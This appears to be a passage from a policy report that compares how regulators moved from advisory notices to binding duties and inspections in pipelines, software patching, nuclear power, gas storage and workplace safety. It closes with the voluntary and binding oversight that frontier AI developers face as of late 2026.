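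A later version of the directive, summarized in the cybersecurity firm Dragos' *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), requires companies to write an implementation plan that identifies their critical systems and covers matters such as access control and continuous monitoring. The change lets companies with different equipment use different methods, but it also makes compliance harder to check, because an inspector has to judge whether each plan is good enough instead of looking for a listed measure. PHMSA's inspectors have a similar problem with the flexible wording of the gas storage practices.

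TSA meant its directives on pipeline and railway cybersecurity to be temporary, but it has repeatedly renewed them and has now issued more than 20. They bind only the companies that TSA has notified, and the public had no formal chance to comment before they took effect.

A permanent rule would fix these problems. TSA asked for early comments in 2022 and published its proposal, *Enhancing Surface Cyber Risk Management* (2024), on 7 November 2024, with comments due by February 2025. The proposal would cover about 293 pipeline, railway, public transport and bus operators and cost an estimated $2.14 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service reported that the rule was still not final in June 2026, and thought that the Trump administration's orders to reduce regulation might delay or narrow it. The rule was not among the three TSA actions that DHS listed for fiscal year 2026.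 The directives may have made it less urgent, since the most important pipelines already have binding duties.

### Deadlines for fixing exploited software

CISA can impose duties even faster on other parts of the government. Since 2021 it has kept a public list of software flaws that attackers are already using, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. When CISA adds a flaw, civilian federal agencies must fix it by a set date, but for most private companies the list is only advice.

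The design saves time because CISA set the general duty once, in a binding operational directive, and can apply it to each new flaw without making another rule. Congress did something similar with its list of air pollutants. But CISA is directing other federal agencies, which must comply by law, so it does not need the procedures that protect private firms.

The available figures do not allow a fair test of whether binding deadlines work better than advice under this arrangement. Federal deadlines have historically averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The telecoms company Verizon found that organisations in general took a median of 43 days to fix a listed flaw completely in 2025. These organisations had completely fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws, down from 38 percent the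 year before, according to Verizon figures that CISA officials quoted in CyberScoop.

Agencies were allowed two to three weeks to patch but may have taken longer, so these figures don't show that they patch twice as fast as everyone else. The 2021 directive made them report their progress but did not penalise missed deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Agencies and companies also run different systems. A better test would compare how long each group took to fix the same flaws, counting from the day CISA listed them. The progress reports could supply the data for agencies.

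On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced the 2021 directive and an older one from 2019. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) gives AI as one reason, because attackers who use it may need less time to exploit a flaw after the software's maker releases a fix. Agencies must now consider four things:

- whether the affected system is exposed to the internet
- whether the flaw is on CISA's list
- whether an attacker could automate every step of the attack
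- whether the attacker would gain partial or total control

When a flaw meets all four criteria at their most serious, the agency must fix it within three days and check whether someone has already broken in. Federal News Network reported that three criteria are enough for the three-day deadline.

CISA tested the criteria on one agency's flaws and found that only about 1 percent would need a fix within three days, while more than 60 percent could wait for the next system update. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA had rejected a 24-hour deadline because it thought three days was fast but achievable. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the list, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet even the three-day deadline. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to put the new procedures in place, so it is too early to say who was right.

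CISA can also set shorter deadlines. On Tuesday, 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until that Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

Some private companies will have to follow similar rules. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making its new rules on software flaws mandatory by the same December date to match the directive (FedRAMP, 2026). The government can therefore make advice binding on its suppliers through its purchasing terms, without regulating the whole industry.

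### The cases compared

How long a case took depends heavily on where the count begins. For reactor vessel heads, the NRC's order came 179 months after its 1988 letter on corrosion but only 18 months after its 2001 bulletin. Counting from the NRC's earliest notices, around 1979, would add about nine years to the 179 months.

Binding duties came much sooner after accidents than after advisory notices. The FAA acted four days after the Paris DC-10 crash and three days after the death on Southwest Flight 1380. TSA acted in the same month as the Colonial attack. The NRC took 11 months after workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse, and PHMSA took 14 months after the Aliso Canyon leak began. These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often regulators act in time. But they do show that agencies which had spent years advising could act within days or months once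 the harm was public. Acting quickly did not guarantee a good remedy. The FAA issued its first 737 MAX directive nine days after the Lion Air crash but left the dangerous software in place.

The table gives times in calendar months from the first notice. For aviation, the "permanent rule" is the directive that set the lasting remedy, though the FAA has since changed some of these directives.

| Hazard | First notice | First binding duty | Permanent rule | Months to binding duty | Months to permanent rule |
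|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor vessel heads | March 1988 | February 2003 | September 2008 | 179 | 246 |
| DC-10 cargo door | May 1972 | March 1974 | March 1974 | 22 | 22 |
| CFM56-7B fan blades (US) | March 2017 | April 2018 | May 2018 | 13 | 14 |
| 737 MAX flight controls | November 2018 | November 2018 | November 2020 | Less than 1 | 24 |
| Gas storage wells | July 1997 | December 2016 | February 2020 | 233 | 271 |
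| Pipeline cybersecurity | Before 2021 | May 2021 | Not final in June 2026 | At least 5 | At least 66 |
| Combustible dust | 2006 | No specific duty | None; OSHA dropped it in 2017 | – | – |
| Exploited software flaws, private firms | 2021 | None for most firms | None | – | – |

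## How is each site inspected, and does inspection reduce harm?

Regulators usually write binding duties in general terms, because one text has to fit every site. They then have to decide what a duty means at each site and check that the operator has carried it out. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, the NRC did this at every operating US nuclear plant and published what its inspectors found. PHMSA set out to inspect gas storage sites, several times as many as there were nuclear plants, with a new inspectorate. Neither agency can easily show that its inspections prevented a disaster. The best evidence that inspection reduces harm comes from ordinary workplaces and factories, where injuries and pollution are common enough to measure.

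### A general order after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. The emergency generators started, but about 40 minutes later a tsunami flooded the site, and five of the six reactors lost all alternating current. Operators lost the ability to cool three reactors, one after several hours and the others after about 36 and 70 hours, and the fuel in all three was damaged.

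In 2002, after the September 11 attacks, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for large explosions and fires, but it assumed that these would damage only part of one reactor. Fukushima showed that a natural disaster could disable several reactors at a site at once. An NRC task force saw no imminent danger at US plants but still recommended explicit requirements for events more severe than a plant was designed to withstand (beyond-design-basis events).

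The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies*, issued on 12 March 2012, sets out its technical requirements in less than a page. Each operator must be able to keep the reactor core and the spent fuel pool cool, and keep the containment working, after the site loses all alternating current power and its normal access to cooling water. It must be able to do this at all the site's reactors at once. Operators must also give the equipment "reasonable protection" from external events and train staff to use it.

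The order divides the response into three phases. Operators first rely on installed equipment. They then connect portable pumps and generators stored at the site, and finally bring in enough equipment and supplies from elsewhere to continue indefinitely. The NRC did not specify how many pumps a plant needed, where to keep them or how many hours each phase should last.

Operating plants had to submit a plan by 28 February 2013 and finish the work within two refuelling cycles of submitting it or by the end of 2016, whichever came first. The NRC called the measures necessary for adequate protection of the public, so the backfit rule did not require it to show that the benefits justified the cost. It also said in the same order that the plants posed no imminent threat and could keep running. Both statements can be true if a risk is small in any one year but too large to leave alone for decades.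 The NRC had been less able to explain how both could be true in its draft order for Davis-Besse, which gave the plant only weeks.

### How the industry wrote the detail

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI) proposed its own approach, FLEX (diverse and flexible mitigation capability), in December 2011, three months before the order. The proposal and other comments led NRC staff to set goals for operators and prescribe less than the task force had envisaged.

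NEI then wrote NEI 12-06, a guide to complying with the order. The NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2012) describes how the two organisations negotiated the text. NEI submitted a draft on 4 May 2012. On 31 May the NRC published a draft endorsement with a list of exceptions, and it received seven public comments. NEI revised the guide in July and again in August to incorporate most of the exceptions, and the NRC endorsed the revised guide on 29 August.

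In one of a few remaining clarifications, the NRC told operators to keep an up-to-date estimate of how long each plant could cope using only its installed equipment, because a later modification might shorten that time. Staff would then have to get the portable pumps running sooner.

The NRC accepted the guide, NEI 12-06, as one way to comply with its order, rather than incorporating it by reference, and agreed to judge other methods case by case. Because the duty was in the order itself, the NRC did not have to decide whether every "should" in the guide was a duty, as PHMSA did with the API's gas storage practices. If an operator departed from the guide, the inspector could still ask whether the operator's pumps would cool the reactor. Operators used alternatives, and NEI added some of them to a later edition. The NRC's *Compliance with Order EA-12-049* (2016) endorsed that edition with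 "exceptions, additions, and clarifications".

This arrangement depends on the NRC having staff who can judge an unfamiliar method. It also puts some pressure on operators to follow the guide, since an operator that departs from it has to persuade the NRC that the alternative works.

### From a plan to a check of the equipment

On the day of the order, the NRC also used section 50.54(f) to make operators recalculate the flood and earthquake hazards at their sites with current methods. The recalculations took years, so operators wrote their plans before they knew the results. In most plans, operators stated that they had not taken the new hazards into account.

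NRC staff reviewed each plan, listed the questions it left open and audited the operator's answers. According to the NRC's *Update on Tier 1 Activities*, by autumn 2015 staff had completed 49 of 61 audits, and eight sites had reported full compliance with the order. Inspectors had finished inspecting only one site, Watts Bar in Tennessee. Nine sites had extra time because their strategies relied on new containment vents that a separate order required.

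The NRC wrote a temporary instruction for the inspections, a procedure for checking a particular issue outside the normal inspection programme. The instruction, *Inspection of the Implementation of Mitigation Strategies and Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2015), allows about 100 hours per site, with 80 for the mitigation strategies and the rest for fuel pool instruments and for emergency staffing and communications.

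Inspectors confirmed that the operator had procedures for each extreme hazard that applied to the site, such as floods, hurricanes or severe cold. They then examined 6 to 12 features of those procedures, chosen from a longer list. For example, they might check whether the procedures named the torches that workers would need in a dark building, or whether workers could finish an urgent step before the batteries ran out. They also checked how the operator stored, maintained and tested the portable equipment.

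| Step | Who did it | When | What it settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | NRC | March 2012 | The general duty |
| Guide | NEI, with NRC endorsement | August 2012 | An acceptable method |
| Plan | Each operator | By February 2013 | How that site would comply |
| Audit and safety evaluation | NRC staff | Mostly 2013 to 2018 | Whether the plan was good enough |
| Inspection | NRC inspectors | Reports from June 2015 to August 2019 | Whether the site matched the plan |
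| Rule | NRC | August 2019 | A permanent duty for current and future plants |

The NRC's *Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/191 Summary of Findings* lists results for 60 sites. Inspectors made a total of 13 findings at ten of them. All 13 were green, the NRC's lowest category of safety significance, though one also led to a formal notice of violation.

Many of the faults were hard to see in a plan. LaSalle in Illinois did not have enough electrical cable for one of its equipment deployment routes. Cooper in Nebraska kept its satellite phones where they might not survive the event. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, wax could begin to form in the diesel fuel between 4 and -7 degrees Fahrenheit, but the site had to plan for -20, according to the NRC's *Temporary Instruction (TI) 2515/191 Cross Regional Panel Meeting Summary*. Wax can clog a fuel filter and stop a pump. Inspections started only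 after NRC staff had issued a safety evaluation of the site's strategy, so the paper review had not caught these problems.

The low number of findings is probably due partly to good preparation, since operators had years of notice and knew what inspectors would look at. But inspectors may also have differed in strictness. None of the 17 sites in the NRC's southeastern region had a finding, compared with ten of the 43 sites elsewhere. If the ten sites had been scattered at random, the chance that none would be in that region is about 1 in 40. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the data. The NRC also tried to keep its judgements consistent. For example, the panel that discussed Beaver Valley included staff from headquarters and all four regions.

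At 100 hours each, the 60 inspections took about 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person, not counting preparation and reports. This was a small part of the effort. Most of the seven years between the order and the rule were spent writing and reviewing plans, waiting for refuelling shutdowns and arguing over the rule.

### What the 2019 rule left out

The NRC proposed a permanent rule in November 2015 and published it on 9 August 2019, three days after its last inspection report. The rule extended the order's requirements to future plants. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) gives a cost of only about $110,000 per site, or $7.2 million in total, because existing plants had already done nearly all the work.

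An earlier version would also have required operators to protect their portable equipment against the recalculated floods and earthquakes, and to meet requirements for drills, staffing and communications. The NRC had estimated that a version with the flood and earthquake requirement would cost about $141 million in present value. In January 2019, three of the five commissioners voted to remove these requirements.

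*Staff Requirements*, a memo by the Commission's secretary (Vietti-Cook, 2019), gives the majority's reasons. The majority concluded that the 2012 orders already gave adequate protection, so any further requirements had to pass the backfit rule's cost-benefit test. They found no basis for saying that requirements on matters such as drills and staffing would substantially increase safety. For floods and earthquakes, the NRC would use the information it had already requested to decide plant by plant whether to change a licence.

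The two other commissioners objected. Commissioner Burns wrote that the rule would "significantly weaken what will be the agency's most enduring action" after Fukushima, according to the Exchange Monitor's *Divided NRC Approves Post-Fukushima Nuclear Safety Rule*. He argued that the majority had dismissed the Commission's March 2015 decision that operators needed to address the recalculated floods in their strategies. The majority answered that such internal memos should not impose mandatory duties on operators.

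In a letter to senators that the NRC (2019) released, Commissioner Baran called the decision a "complete U-turn". He said no commenter on the proposed rule had questioned the need to protect the equipment from the actual hazards at each site. The NRC's account of the comments largely supports him. Commenters had asked the agency to move the requirement to another paragraph, so that operators could respond by changing their strategies as well as by protecting equipment. The NRC agreed with them "in part" and deleted the requirement.

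In *Industry Concern with the Wording of the Drill and Exercises Requirements*, Pollock (2017) wrote on behalf of NEI that the industry supported issuing the rule. He objected to its wording on drills.

According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Guts a Critical Safety Regulation*, the recalculations had shown that roughly two-thirds of US plants faced flood hazards beyond what their designers had allowed for. The deleted requirement therefore covered a common problem, although these plants would not necessarily lose their emergency equipment in a flood. The NRC pointed out that the original designs contained safety margins, and many operators had been revising their strategies to deal with the new estimates.

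The majority had a reasonable case for deciding plant by plant, because flood risks vary so much between sites. But that approach means the NRC has to justify each change separately, as it had to with Davis-Besse in 2001. If the rule had included the requirement, an operator would have had to show that its pumps would survive the flood, whereas now the NRC has to show that the licence needs changing. The NRC kept drills in its guidance, according to its regulatory analysis, but an operator can propose a different way to meet the rule.

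### Inspectors who stay at the plant

The post-Fukushima inspections added to a permanent system. The NRC has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. They have an office on site, can walk through the plant without an appointment and see how staff deal with problems from day to day. Specialists from the regional offices visit to examine particular subjects. The programme continues until the plant shuts down for good, according to the NRC's inspection manual.

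Much of inspection is checking how the operator finds and fixes its own faults. In its 2026 procedure, the NRC tells inspectors to concentrate on the results of an operator's repair programme, especially for the equipment that matters most to safety. One inspector cannot examine every valve and pump, but can learn a good deal by following a sample of faults from report to repair.

An NRC working group that reviewed remote inspection found broad agreement, inside and outside the agency, that inspecting in person was the most effective method for most of the agency's inspection work. The group also favoured doing some parts remotely. Agreement among people who do the work is weaker evidence than a comparison of results, but the missing cable at LaSalle suggests why in-person inspection might be more effective.

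Resident inspectors can miss a problem even when they are on site every day. At Davis-Besse, they saw boric acid but did not know what it meant. For the Fukushima inspections, the NRC trained inspectors on the specific subject, recorded the sessions for later inspectors and provided headquarters support for every inspection. Resident inspectors may also grow too close to the people they oversee, so the NRC has traditionally moved them to another site after no more than seven years.

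### Four hundred gas storage sites

PHMSA began with no inspectors for underground gas storage. To learn about the industry, it sent a team to eight operators between May and July 2017, after its interim rule took effect but before existing sites had to comply. PHMSA's *Underground Natural Gas Storage Facility Safety Site Assessment Report* (2017) covers five old oil or gas fields, three salt caverns and an aquifer. Each visit lasted about two and a half days, including a half-day tour. The visits were not inspections, since the operators had volunteered, the team did not review their written records in detail, and PHMSA took no enforcement action.

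None of the eight had finished preparing for the rule, though most expected to finish by the January 2018 deadline. Many were dealing with API's "shall" provisions before its "should" provisions, even though the interim rule had made both compulsory. Almost all relied partly on unwritten procedures and training, which was a particular concern because much of the workforce was close to retirement. Operators also found it hard to verify the training of outside contractors, who often regarded gas storage as a less important market than oil and gas production.

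The team also found that the operators generally had good site security and emergency plans, and monitored their wells in several ways. Those that checked pressure and flow data daily or weekly were the best placed to notice a problem early.

Some operators planned to spread their risk assessments over five to eight years and leave most of the wells until the end. PHMSA warned that this could delay repairs and cause a shortage of crews and equipment when many operators rushed to finish at the same time. Its final rule limited such delays by setting an interim deadline.

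PHMSA believed the eight were a cross-section of the industry. But operators that volunteer for a visit are probably better prepared than those that don't, so conditions across the industry may have been worse.

When the GAO published *Natural Gas Storage* (2017), the interim standards applied to 415 sites. In 2018 PHMSA set a goal of inspecting all of them within five years, or about 80 a year. It expected all 25 eligible states to help, but only ten agreed. According to the GAO's *Natural Gas Storage* (2019), this raised PHMSA's own workload almost 60 percent above its first estimate.

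GAO found that, with the extra work, PHMSA could not be sure it had enough staff to meet its goal. The agency had also not used a workforce analysis to inform its budget requests. Officials said they would not have enough data to improve their staffing analysis until 2022 or 2023, when the five years would be nearly over. GAO recommended that PHMSA study its staffing continuously and find out why states had declined, and the agency agreed to both.

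The wait mattered because about 10,000 of the 17,000 storage wells had design features similar to those of the well that failed at Aliso Canyon, according to PHMSA's data. The last sites inspected could go five years under a binding rule before an inspector checked whether they complied. The nuclear inspections took about as long, but every nuclear site already had resident inspectors.

### Random inspections and workplace injuries

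The effect of an inspection is hard to measure because safety agencies tend to send inspectors to places with many recent injuries. Some of those places had an unlucky year and would improve anyway, which makes inspection look more effective than it is. Others are dangerous year after year, and their continued injuries make inspection look useless.

California's workplace safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces the agency had picked with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces went on to have about 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs, as Levine (2012) told a committee of the House of Representatives. The researchers found no sign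 that inspections reduced employment, sales or firms' chances of survival. According to a US Department of Labor summary, the study compared changes over time in the two groups, which helps to account for any differences that existed before the inspections.

This is strong evidence because the agency chose which workplaces to visit at random rather than by an official's judgement. A 9 percent reduction is a large effect for a single visit, though modest for any one workplace. The larger fall in costs may mean that inspections prevented some of the more serious injuries, but a few expensive claims can greatly change a cost figure.

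The same three researchers later found a similar effect nationally in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), a study of an OSHA programme that had also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, again a reduction of about 9 percent. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented more than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using machine learning to help choose workplaces.

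Penalties also seem to matter. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Effectiveness of Occupational Health and Safety Regulatory Enforcement* (Tompa et al., 2016) found strong evidence that inspections leading to penalties reduce injuries, and moderate evidence that inspections without penalties have no effect. These results do not conflict with the random studies, which measured the average effect of all inspections, with and without penalties. But such reviews include many studies where officials chose whom to inspect and whom to fine. Fined workplaces differ from others, so the penalties may not be what reduced injuries.

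### Publicising the penalty

An inspection can also affect firms that the inspector never visits. From 2009, OSHA issued press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) compared the effects of penalties just above and just below the cutoff. Employers in the two groups had committed similar violations, but OSHA normally publicised only the penalties above the cutoff.

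After OSHA issued a press release about one workplace, it found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, and injuries fell too. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

Press releases can't replace inspections, because OSHA needs an inspection to discover the violation. Publicity also works only if somebody reads the news and acts on it. Johnson's evidence suggests employers mainly feared a costly reaction from their workers. Publicity might achieve less in an industry where workers have little bargaining power or where the people at risk live far away.

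### When the firm pays its own auditor

Governments with too few inspectors often rely on private auditors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, certain factories had to hire an auditor each year to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They divided 473 factories at random into two groups, and one group kept the existing system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

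Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution modestly, by 0.21 standard deviations. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

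Regulated firms can sometimes reasonably pay for inspection. PHMSA charges gas storage operators user fees that support its programme, but the operators do not choose their inspectors or set their pay. In Gujarat, the auditors depended on the goodwill of the factories they were judging until the central fund removed that dependence.

### More inspections, little change

Simply inspecting more often may achieve little. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports another experiment in Gujarat, in which Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to double the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 factories. The regulator also had to assign the extra visits at random, and compliance rose only slightly.

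The researchers think the extra inspections went to the wrong factories. When officials chose where to go, they visited the factories they expected to be dirtiest up to ten times a year and half of all factories less than once a year. Random visits found fewer of the extreme polluters, whom the regulator was most willing to punish. According to the researchers' model, an inspection that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as one chosen at random. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions, but the small effect of doubling inspections was measured directly in the experiment.

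This result is consistent with the success of random inspections in California because the workplaces were in different situations. The Californian workplaces often had no other reason to expect an inspector, and a visit could expose hazards that were cheap to fix. Many of the Indian factories already knew that they were breaking the limits, and complying could require expensive equipment. Another visit mattered to them only if a serious penalty was likely to follow.

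### Voluntary programmes

The US chemical industry's trade association started Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. For years, the association did not require outside checks or expel members who failed to follow the codes.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used emissions data from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. Members' emissions did not improve faster than non-members', and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used data up to 2001 and estimated that members' plants released 15.9 percent more pollution,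 weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants.

The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents, estimating in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that the programme reduced them by about 69 percent. One explanation is that an explosion destroys a company's own plant and damages the whole industry's reputation, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, a voluntary programme works best where preventing the harm is already in firms' own interest.

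These studies are weaker than the experiments because companies chose whether to join. Firms with bad records might have joined to improve their image, and careful firms might have joined because they already met the codes. The researchers used statistical methods to allow for this, but none is as reliable as assigning firms at random, so the exact size of either effect is uncertain.

### Disasters are too rare to count

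All of these studies measured something that happens often. Gas storage shows how much harder it is to study a disaster. GAO identified 93 releases of gas from US storage sites between 2000 and 2018, of which only three were major. With about 400 sites, that is one major release for roughly every 2,500 years of operating a site:

400 sites × 19 years ÷ 3 major releases ≈ 2,500

Suppose PHMSA inspected a random half of the sites and never visited the rest, and that inspection cut the risk of a major release by half. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that effect by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 70 major releases in total. At the historical rate, that would take more than 500 years. Even if they counted releases of every size, of which 93 are known, it would take nearly 20 years. A regulator could therefore see no major accident for a decade whether its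 inspection programme was excellent or useless.

Regulators usually respond by counting something more common, such as violations, small leaks or minor injuries. This helps only if the common events have the same causes as the disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had treated its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Wearing gloves and holding handrails can prevent injuries, but it doesn't stop a tank from overfilling. Davis-Besse likewise had the NRC's best rating in every category while acid was eating through its reactor lid.

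The number of inspections is an even weaker measure, because it shows only how much work the agency did. In 2019, GAO criticised PHMSA for lacking performance goals that reflected its efforts to improve safety.

PHMSA could have learned more from the order in which it inspected sites. It could not visit 400 sites at once, so some had to wait years. If it had inspected the riskiest sites first and the rest in random order, it could have compared corrosion and small leaks at the sites it had reached with those at sites still waiting. Corrosion can cause storage wells to fail, so this comparison would have been more informative than a count of visits, and it would have cost very little. It would not, however, have directly measured the risk of another Aliso Canyon.

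## What is voluntary and what is binding for frontier AI developers now?

As of December 2026, frontier AI developers are subject to most of the instruments that other industries came under one at a time over decades. They write their own safety frameworks and let government institutes test their models by agreement. They also have enforceable duties under the European Union's AI Act and state laws such as California's. The United States has no federal statute on frontier model safety, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department's use of export-control law took two new Anthropic models off the market for nearly three weeks.

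In practice, a developer's position under each arrangement depends mostly on who writes the method for judging a model and who can stop a model that fails.

### Safety frameworks and testing agreements

A safety framework usually lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended networks. The developer explains how it will test for each ability and how it will respond if a model has one, which may mean adding safeguards, restricting access or delaying the release. Anthropic published an early framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed.

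The developer writes the method, does much of the testing, decides what the results mean, and can rewrite its safety framework. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. One careless developer could therefore weaken the safeguards at others. The FAA can make a manufacturer's service bulletin legally binding, but no US federal agency can do the same with an AI developer's safety framework.

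The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, expanded its testing agreements with developers in May 2026. The agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). This means the developer no longer controls every test. But CAISI, like the NTSB, can't make anyone act. If it finds a serious problem, the agreement leaves the developer to decide whether to hold the model back.

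### The executive order and the export-control directive

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for developers to give the government up to 30 days to review a frontier model before its public release. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues call this a significant shift for an administration that had put innovation first (*What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*). They also warn that the review could delay new capabilities for companies that rely on these models but don't build them.

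Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a much stronger power. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a named company that it needs a licence for particular exports. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic would need a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models anywhere in the world.

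The restriction took effect the same day. In response, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers but kept its other models available. The letter did not bar US citizens from using the two models, but a company serving the public online would have had trouble checking every user's nationality immediately.

Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block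 unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. He wrote in his letter that Anthropic had taken steps "in close coordination with the US government" to address the risks, according to Asokan (2026) in *US Lifts Export Limitations On Anthropic AI Models*. He based the withdrawal on an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In export control, diversion means that a product reaches people who should not have it. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

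The two accounts are compatible, since a weakness can be narrow and still worth fixing. But outsiders had little evidence by which to judge either account. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its order when Anthropic announced the suspension.

The directive was the first known use of export controls to restrict a model in this way, and it was fast. One reason is that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its provisions on judicial review. The NRC, by contrast, may have to defend an order like the one it drafted for Davis-Besse at a hearing.

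Export law was also not well suited to the hazard. It controls who gets a technology, and most of its tests concern foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check nationalities, an American criminal who knew how to bypass the safeguards could have kept using Fable 5 without either the criminal or Anthropic breaching the letter.

### How voluntary is the June framework?

Officials discussed the details of the early-access framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies at the White House on 4 August. The White House did not plan to publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that only invited companies would know how the government meant to vet their models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers were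 unhappy about this. They had good reason, because a developer can't prepare for tests it has never seen. Some secrecy may be justified, since a published test for hacking ability could help people cheat on it or learn from it. That would justify withholding the test questions, but not the procedure or the passing standard.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime" and objects that Congress never authorised it. That overstates the legal position, because a developer can decline a review without breaking the law. But ACUS found that firms follow voluntary guidance when they depend on an agency's goodwill, and AI developers had just seen what might happen if they refused. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Such a request is harder to refuse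 when the official making it can impose export controls the same day.

Reactor operators also felt obliged to follow the NRC's advisory letters in the 1990s, but both they and Congress could read the letters.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page document, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It describes four layers of control, which the National Law Review sets out:

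1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and in use. It looks in particular at cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company deals with them.

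Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties, no supervising agency and no certification process, so it is legally weaker than an NRC bulletin, which at least requires an answer. Under the accord, only the company can stop a model, and the companies will write the method themselves through regular meetings to develop standards and best practices.

The external audit is in principle the most useful of the four layers, but the accord lacks the rules needed to make it credible. According to the National Law Review, the accord sets no auditor qualifications, independence standard or testing method, and doesn't require companies to publish the results. A company could therefore choose and pay its own auditor, the arrangement under which auditors in Gujarat concealed most breaches of the pollution limit. AI developers may choose better auditors than the Gujarat factories did,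 but the accord gives outsiders no way to find out.

Near the end of the accord, the signatories say that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The gas storage industry took a similar position when it asked PHMSA to make API's practices binding, and then disputed the wording. Congress would have to write most of the content before it could codify the accord.

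### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union (2024) put much of this content into law with the AI Act. The Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training used more than 10^23 operations. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, although the Commission is reviewing that threshold, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*.

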